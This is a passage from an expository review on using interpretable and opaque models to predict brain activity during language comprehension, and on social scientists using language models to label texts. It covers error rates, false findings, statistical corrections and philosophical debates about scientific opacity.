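Most of the useful features were among the 128 most general, or 0.4% of the total. Sparse autoencoders lost a great deal when researchers used them to reconstruct GPT-4's activity, but fine detail seems to matter much less for predicting fMRI. Lepori and colleagues acknowledge that this may be partly because a voxel contains hundreds of thousands of neurons, so the scan blurs fine distinctions between them.

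The method found a group of voxels that respond to sentences about people, although the team had not set out to find one. In five of the eight participants, most of these voxels were in a region that other researchers associate with thinking about other people's minds.

But someone still has to name the features, and the obvious name can be wrong. Two of the most common features responded only to the first piece of text in a sentence, so their average over the sentence measured only how few pieces it had.

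### Checking the answers

Readable questions are useful only if the language models answer them reliably. Benara and colleagues tested their models on 54 sets of texts with known answers. Accuracy was fairly high overall but close to chance on one set, where the question was whether a text was about mathematics research. The models kept answering yes for papers from other fields that used equations. The questions about the stories were generally easier, but ten words may be too few for anyone to tell whether a passage describes a journey.

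Predictive accuracy is a poor check on whether the answers are correct. Asking 674 questions about every stretch of text requires over 100 million answers, so Benara and colleagues trained a small model to answer all 674 at once. It disagreed with the original answers 11.5% of the time, yet the average correlation with brain activity fell only from 0.114 to 0.111. The method can therefore use less computation, but a map labeled "journey" could predict well even if many of the answers about journeys were wrong, so someone has to check a sample of the answers by hand.

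### Whether a question names a cause

Even when its answers are correct, a question can predict a voxel's activity without describing what the voxel responds to. Stories tend to describe scenery and movement when they mention places, so a voxel that responds to any of these could get a high weight for a question about places. The reviewer points out that visual areas had positive weights for a question about texture, although the participants were only listening, and asks what this could mean.

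*Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (2026) cites evidence that the rate of words and the position of a passage can also strongly affect how well a language model seems to predict the brain. Another problem arises when researchers randomly split moments from the same story between the training and test sets. Because brain activity changes slowly, a model can then do well just by matching neighbouring moments. The question-based studies avoided this second problem by testing on separate stories.

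Singh and colleagues compared their maps with published brain maps for 27 of the questions. The average correlation was only 0.17, but 26 of the 27 were positive. The maps were also correlated across the three original participants, averaging 0.30. Both results suggest that the maps reflect real patterns in brain activity, but the same confusion between places and scenery could appear in every listener.

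For a stronger test, they used a method that Antonello, Singh and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Generative causal testing to bridge data-driven models and scientific theories*. They had new stories written in which each paragraph emphasised one of the questions, and scanned one participant while they listened. If a voxel has a high weight for places, it should respond strongly to the paragraph about places. Across the whole cortex, the average correlation between the weights and the responses was 0.16. In the 1% of voxels that the model predicted best, the average correlation was 0.43, and the match was statistically significant for 8 of the 35 questions.

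This is better evidence of a cause because the researchers decided what each paragraph contained. But a paragraph full of places probably also contains more scenery than usual. To separate the two, they would need to use pairs of paragraphs with equally vivid scenery, where only one of each pair names a location, and scan more than one person.

### From what a region responds to, to how it works

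A successful experiment of that kind would show which words make a region more active, but not what the region does with them. Serre and Pavlick (2025), in *From Prediction to Understanding*, argue that to avoid the risk of replacing one black box with another, researchers have to identify the mechanisms behind a model's predictions, connect them to established theories of the brain, and test the hypotheses that follow.

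Serre and Pavlick give the example of Ptolemy, whose system of circles upon circles accurately predicted how the planets move but was wrong about what moved them. His system was perfectly readable, so readability doesn't ensure that a model has the right explanation. Similarly, in a recent experiment, an opaque network trained on simulated orbits predicted them very well but failed on related physics problems. This suggests that it had not learned Newton's laws, even though those laws had generated all its data.

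Researchers look inside language models for mechanisms that the brain might also use. For example, they can make a model answer "good" with "bad" by adding a pattern of activity that represents opposites, or with "bueno" by adding one that represents Spanish. If the brain stores relations between meanings in a similar way, the same kind of addition should work on recordings of brain activity, which neuroscientists can test. The brain's mechanism may turn out to be different, but they would still learn something from the test.

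Researchers cannot get a hypothesis like this from the 35 questions, because the questions describe the text and contain no process that could be compared with the brain's. A language model contains such a process, and researchers can change any part of it and see what happens, which they can rarely do with a person. The opaque model may therefore be more useful for finding out how the brain understands language, if someone can work out how the model does it.

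## Labelling texts for research with a language model

In the brain studies, language models answered questions about stories, and a regression used the answers. Social scientists also use language models to answer questions about texts, but in much larger collections. Suppose a political scientist wants to know whether one party's supporters post more hostile messages than another's. A million posts are too many to read, so the researcher writes a definition of hostility and gives it to a language model along with each post. A program converts the model's replies to ones and zeros, and the researcher compares the two groups as if people had assigned the labels.

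Researchers used to pay assistants to label the texts, or trained a classifier on examples the assistants had labelled. With a language model, they can make a new classifier by writing a prompt, without labelled examples. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 93 papers that tested this practice or gave advice on it. Of these, 85 recommended it, at least under some conditions, but 48 of the 85 did not address how to check the labels.

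A wrong grade harms a student even if the average grade is right. In research that uses labelled posts to compare two groups, no single post is important by itself, but even an accurate model's few mistakes matter unless they affect both groups equally.

### How accurate labels can produce a false finding

In an invented example, 10% of the posts in group A and 10% of those in group B are hostile. The model catches 90% of the hostile posts in both groups. It also wrongly flags 5% of the harmless posts in group A and 10% in group B, perhaps because people in group B use more sarcasm. If $p$ is the true share of hostile posts, $s$ the share of these that the model catches and $f$ the share of harmless posts that it wrongly flags, the measured share is

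$$m = s\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

This gives $0.09 + 0.045 = 13.5\%$ for group A and $0.09 + 0.09 = 18\%$ for group B. The researcher would report that group B is a third more hostile, although the two groups are equally hostile. Yet the model labels 94.5% of group A's posts and 90% of group B's correctly, or about 92% overall.

Labelling more posts makes the problem worse. With 100 posts per group, the standard error of the difference is about 5 percentage points, so a gap of 4.5 points could easily be chance. With 10,000 posts per group, it is about 0.5 points, so the false difference looks certain.

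The same error rates can also hide or reverse a real difference. If 15% of group A's posts and 10% of group B's were hostile, the measured rates would be 17.75% and 18%, which are almost equal. If the true rates were 12% and 10%, the measured rates would be 15.2% and 18%, and group B would wrongly appear more hostile.

A less accurate model could serve this researcher better. Suppose another model catches 85% of the hostile posts and wrongly flags 15% of the harmless ones in both groups. It is right only 85% of the time, and its estimate of 22% hostility in each group is far too high, but it correctly shows no difference between the groups. It would shrink any real difference by 30% without reversing it.

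### The best-ranked method and the research question

In *Algorithmic Tradeoffs, Applied NLP, and the State-of-the-Art Fallacy*, Alvero, Dong and colleagues (2025) criticise what they call the state-of-the-art fallacy, the belief that the method computer scientists currently rank highest will also work best for any question in social science. Computer scientists rank methods mainly by accuracy on shared test collections, which helps them choose parts for larger systems. A sociologist usually wants to learn about the people who wrote one particular body of text. A high rank is little help if the method's errors differ between those people, or if nobody can tell which features of the text produced the result.

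Alvero and colleagues tested the belief on 238,892 essays by applicants to the University of California. An earlier study had used the same essays to predict the applicants' scores on the SAT, an American admissions test. It used a topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together, called topics, and described each essay as a mixture of 70 topics. A linear regression then gave each topic a weight. This method, which is fairly easy to interpret, explained 48.6% of the variation in SAT scores, with a typical error of 125 points.

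Most of the newer methods did worse, explaining between about 5% and 44%. The exception was boosted trees applied to the same topics, which explained 49.5%, a gain of less than one percentage point, with about the same typical error. A neural network with 484,200 learned numbers had a typical error of 143 points. Researchers who had tried only the fashionable methods might have concluded that the essays contained little information about test scores. The topic model also let researchers report findings in plain words, such as that students who write about taking part in debates tend to have higher scores.

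This result comes from one dataset, and Alvero and colleagues acknowledge that they may have stopped testing just before reaching the right model. They ran these tests in 2020, so the comparison doesn't include a large modern language model trained on the essays. Language models have usually beaten simpler methods on text. The result shows that a higher-ranked method won't always do better, but it is weak evidence that older methods are generally as good.

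Alvero and colleagues also had four newer language models write admissions essays, and used a classifier trained on real essays to guess the writers' backgrounds. It attributed between 74% and 90% of the artificial essays to applicants with a college-educated parent, compared with 51% of real applicants. The classifier was not very accurate, and the models had no instructions to write as any particular kind of person. A model that writes mostly in one group's style may also mislabel other groups' texts more often, which would produce unequal errors like those in the example, though Alvero and colleagues didn't test this.

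They advise trying many methods, new and old. They admit this might look like cherry-picking but consider the risk small compared with that of forcing one method on every question. Trying many methods is reasonable when researchers choose one by how well it predicts data it hasn't seen, but much more dangerous when each method gives a different answer to the research question and researchers choose after seeing the answers.

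### How often the conclusions are wrong

Baumann and colleagues measured this danger. They use the term "LLM hacking" for any case where a researcher reaches a wrong conclusion because of how they set up a language model, intentionally or not. The name comes from p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result.

The team collected 37 labelling tasks from 21 datasets that already had human labels. In one task, the labeller decides whether sentences from British party manifestos are economically left-wing or right-wing. Eighteen language models, each with five to seven prompts per task, produced 13 million labels. The team then tested 2,361 hypotheses. One was that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing sentences than Labour ones. About half the hypotheses compared groups recorded in the original data, and the rest compared texts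 with and without a certain keyword.

For each hypothesis, Baumann and colleagues ran one regression on the human labels and one on each set of model labels. They counted the conclusion from a set of model labels as wrong if its regression showed a significant difference that the human labels did not, failed to show one that they did, or showed one in the opposite direction.

| Source of labels | False difference | Missed difference | Reversed difference | Overall risk |
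|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 29% | 37% | 7% | 37% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The first column of percentages covers hypotheses for which the human labels showed no significant difference, and the next two cover the rest. The overall risk gives both kinds of hypothesis equal weight, so 31% is not the share of the 2,361 conclusions that were wrong. The paper's closing recommendations give 27% for the largest models and 47% for the smallest, instead of 31% and 50%.

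Larger models did better, but with diminishing returns. In the Llama family, going from 1 billion to 8 billion weights lowered overall risk by about 14 points, while going from 8 billion to 70 billion lowered it by only 5. Nearly all of the improvement came from missing or reversing fewer real differences. The largest Llama model produced false differences as often as the smallest, and more than three times as often as random labels did. Random mistakes rarely correlate with the groups a researcher is comparing, so the models' mistakes must often be systematic, as in the example of the hostile posts. The study's models are from 2024 and 2025, and stronger ones may do better, but these results give no reason to expect that capability alone will remove false differences.

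High accuracy didn't guarantee a correct conclusion either. On one task about essays, some combinations of model and prompt had an F1 score of 93% and still led to the wrong conclusion half the time. The team also looked for characteristics that predicted errors, but together these explained only 15% of the variation, so a researcher who knew them all would still have little idea which conclusions were wrong. Accuracy accounted for 7.7% of that explained variation, and the style of the prompt for about 0.1%. Even when GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion, the estimated size of the difference was off by about 40% on average.

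Someone who wanted a particular result could nearly always get it by choosing the right model and prompt. Where the human labels showed no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference in 94% of cases. This figure reflects the freedom to choose more than the quality of the models. Eighteen models and five prompts give 90 combinations. If each had only a 5% chance of a false result and the chances were independent, at least one would produce a false result 99% of the time ($1 - 0.95^{90}$). Even with only the seven best models, at least one combination produced a significant difference in 70% of cases.

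The definition of a wrong conclusion also makes the results look somewhat worse than they are. The team treated $p = 0.05$ as a sharp boundary, so a result with $p = 0.06$ from human labels and one with $p = 0.04$ from model labels count as contradictory, though the evidence is almost the same. False differences were most common near this boundary, at close to 70%. Errors were still frequent far from it, however, and Baumann and colleagues report that their estimates stayed largely stable when they allowed for uncertainty in the human results.

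They also found that using a language model was no safer on tasks where people agreed. This finding is less convincing because the team had removed texts on which the annotators disagreed. As a result, agreement was perfect on most of the tasks where the team could measure it, which left little variation to study.

### Correcting the estimate without understanding the model

A researcher can correct the comparison of hostile posts by having people label a random sample from each group, without finding out why the model makes more mistakes about group B. Suppose they label 1,000 posts from each group and, for simplicity, the samples match the groups exactly. In group B, the model misses 10 hostile posts and wrongly flags 90 harmless ones, so it overstates hostility by 80 posts, or 8 percentage points. Subtracting that from the model's estimate of 18% gives 10%. In group A, it misses 10 and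 wrongly flags 45, an overstatement of 3.5 points, so the estimate of 13.5% also becomes 10%.

Real samples vary by chance, so the researcher also has to decide how much to rely on the model:

$$\hat{p} = \bar{y}_{\text{sample}} + \lambda\,(\bar{m}_{\text{all}} - \bar{m}_{\text{sample}})$$

Here $\bar{y}_{\text{sample}}$ is the share of the sample that people labelled hostile, $\bar{m}_{\text{sample}}$ is the share of the same posts that the model flagged, and $\bar{m}_{\text{all}}$ is the share it flagged in the whole group. With $\lambda = 1$ the formula is the subtraction above, and with $\lambda = 0$ it does not use the model's labels. The model should flag about the same share of a random sample as of the whole group, so any fixed $\lambda$ gives the right answer on average, and the best value is the one with the smallest standard error.

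| Method, with 1,000 human labels per group | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|
| Human labels only ($\lambda = 0$) | 1.34 points |
| Full subtraction ($\lambda = 1$) | 1.21 points |
| Best weights ($\lambda = 0.66$ in group A, 0.49 in group B) | 0.97 points |

To reach 0.97 points with human labels alone, the researcher would need about 1,900 per group. In this example, then, the model saves about 900 human labels per group, however many posts it processes. That is useful, but much less than one might expect from a million automatic labels.

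Baumann and colleagues tested two published methods of this kind. Design-based supervised learning requires only that every text has a known, nonzero chance of being selected for human labelling. Confidence-driven inference tends to select texts that the model is likely to get wrong, corrects for this selection in the calculation, and estimates how much weight to give the model's labels. With as few as 100 human labels, the second method reduced the rate of false differences to about 5%. Using human labels where they existed and model labels everywhere else left the rate at 30% to 38%.

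However, the corrected methods miss more real differences than the uncorrected mixture does, by up to 60 percentage points. With only 100 human labels, a realistic margin of error is wide, and many real differences fall within it. The uncorrected mixture finds more of them partly because it treats the model's labels as certain.

On average, the team got the best results by collecting 1,000 human labels without using a language model. This still gave the wrong conclusion about 20% of the time. The table above suggests that a good correction should beat human labels alone, but its best weights assume that the researcher knows the model's error rates exactly. The team's datasets also had no more than 10,000 texts each, so 1,000 human labels covered at least a tenth of each dataset, which favours the human-only method. A researcher with millions of posts might gain more from a model.

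Labelling posts by hand also takes time. At a minute per post, 2,000 posts take about 33 hours, or twice that if two people read each one. The correction depends on these labels being right. If people mistake group B's sarcasm for hostility as often as the model does, the corrected estimate will still show a false difference.

### When the model changes or disappears

Other researchers may be unable to repeat a study that used a closed model, because the company that runs the model can change it or, as Alvero and colleagues point out, withdraw it at any time. This could affect a lot of research, since more than 80% of the papers that Baumann and colleagues reviewed evaluated models from OpenAI's GPT family.

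Replacing the model with an equally accurate one can still change a study's finding. Suppose 10% of the posts in each group are hostile, and the new model also catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 8% of the harmless posts in group A and 6% in group B. It would label 16.2% of group A's posts and 14.4% of group B's as hostile, so group A would now appear more hostile. Someone who tried to repeat the study could not tell whether the original researcher had made a mistake or the model had changed.

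Researchers can avoid this by using a model with public weights and keeping a copy. Anyone could then reproduce the labels, but also the errors. If the archived model gives estimates of 13.5% and 18%, it will give them every time, and this consistency may make the false difference more convincing.

The sample of human labels is therefore more useful to later researchers than the model. If the original team publishes the posts and the human labels, others can run any model and use the same sample to correct for its errors. Their answers should agree within the margin of error even if they use different models. They would need a new sample of human labels to study new posts, because a model's error rates may change with the subject or the year. Baumann and colleagues recommend publishing both the human and the model labels, listing every model and prompt tried, and registering these choices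 in advance.

Sometimes the texts themselves disappear. The University of California essays no longer exist because the agreement that let researchers use them expired. Alvero and colleagues still have measurements computed from the essays, but nobody can run a newer model on the originals.

### What researchers owe beyond a correct number

A corrected estimate can be reliable even if nobody knows how the model chose the labels. Philosophers disagree about whether that is enough for science. Emily Sullivan argues that understanding is limited by "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon it is supposed to represent, rather than by complexity or opacity in themselves. Doboszewski and Elder (2026) largely build on her view in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*.

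On this view, a readable method is not automatically better. A researcher could count insults from a published list, and anyone could check the arithmetic, but the count might be a poor measure of hostility because friends insult each other in jest. The human sample provides part of the evidence that a language model's labels measure hostility, by showing how closely they match people's judgement. A statistical correction cannot show whether those people's definition captures what matters about hostility.

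Eamon Duede argues in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2023) that scientists can use an opaque model's output to decide what to investigate, then justify their conclusions by other means. If a model flags an unusual burst of hostile posts after an election, a researcher can read those posts and interview the people who wrote them. The posts and interviews then support the finding, so the researcher doesn't need to justify the model's output. This approach doesn't help when a researcher uses a model to measure the rate of hostility across a million posts, because the model's labels are then the evidence.

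Astronomers face a similar problem. The Event Horizon Telescope, a network of radio dishes around the world, produced the first image of a black hole's shadow. Its data have so many gaps that very different images would fit them, so astronomers compared several methods of filling the gaps. They trusted the ring, which was consistent across the methods, but not the bright spots on it, whose positions varied. The telescope also collects data faster than people can analyse them, which makes opaque machine-learning methods attractive.

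Doboszewski and Elder argue that scientists can rely on such methods without opening them up, under four conditions:

1. The training data cover a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities.
2. Scientists keep track of the biases that their choices may introduce.
3. They first test the method in a domain that they have already explored by other means.
4. In a new domain, they trust its results only when these agree with results from independent methods.

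One example is a search for asteroid trails in images from the Hubble Space Telescope. Volunteers found 1,488 trails, which were used to train an opaque classifier. The classifier then found 2,487 more possible trails, and astronomers confirmed 1,701 of them. Nobody needed to know how the classifier worked, because a person could check each trail.

That check is enough for a catalogue of asteroids, but it wouldn't be enough for the hostile posts. A social scientist comparing two rates needs to know about both the classifier's false alarms and the hostile posts it missed. Checking only flagged posts would find only the false alarms, so the human sample has to include posts the classifier didn't flag.

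The third condition is also easy to break. In a cosmology study that Doboszewski and Elder describe, a model estimated the density of matter in a simulated universe to within about 10% from a single galaxy, but it failed on galaxies from a different set of simulations. A labelling model that passes a check on newspaper articles could similarly fail on social media posts.

The fourth condition is harder to meet with text than with telescope data. Three language models may agree on a wrong label because they learned from much of the same writing. Human labels are more independent, as are other kinds of evidence, such as a survey of the people who received the posts.

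Other physicists think science needs more than reliable output. In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) say that every scientific use of a model requires some understanding of its structure and some connection to existing knowledge. They think proprietary language models are better suited to being tools or assistants than scientific models in their own right.

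The disagreement is smaller than it seems. Gambhir and colleagues accept a fast, opaque substitute for a known simulation if scientists have tested where it works and where it fails. They call this testing a form of explanation, while Doboszewski and Elder call it establishing reliability. Both groups could accept a language model as a labelling tool if researchers used a random sample of human labels to correct for its errors, and both would object to using its labels unchecked.

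Gambhir and colleagues also describe a problem in particle physics much like the state-of-the-art fallacy. Physicists often compete to classify jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce, as accurately as possible. But classification is only a step towards estimating a physical quantity, and much of the extra accuracy makes no difference to the final estimate.

Opacity does more harm when a model fails and scientists need to know why. In an example from Doboszewski and Elder, none of the simulations of the black hole at the centre of our galaxy passes all eleven observational tests, and astronomers can't tell whether the physics, the numerical methods or one of the measurements is wrong. A social scientist could be in the same position after finding that a model makes twice as many false alarms about one group. Correcting for the false alarms repairs the estimate, but the researcher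 still doesn't know whether they come from sarcasm, dialect or an unclear definition of hostility. If the definition is unclear, the researcher should probably change the question.

In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett warn more broadly that scientists who rely on AI may believe they understand more than they do. Researchers may also come to favour questions that suit the tools and mistake these for all the questions worth asking. A team that can label a million posts in an afternoon has a strong reason to study how often people are hostile online, and less reason to spend months asking them why. Even a perfectly corrected rate for each group would not explain the hostility.
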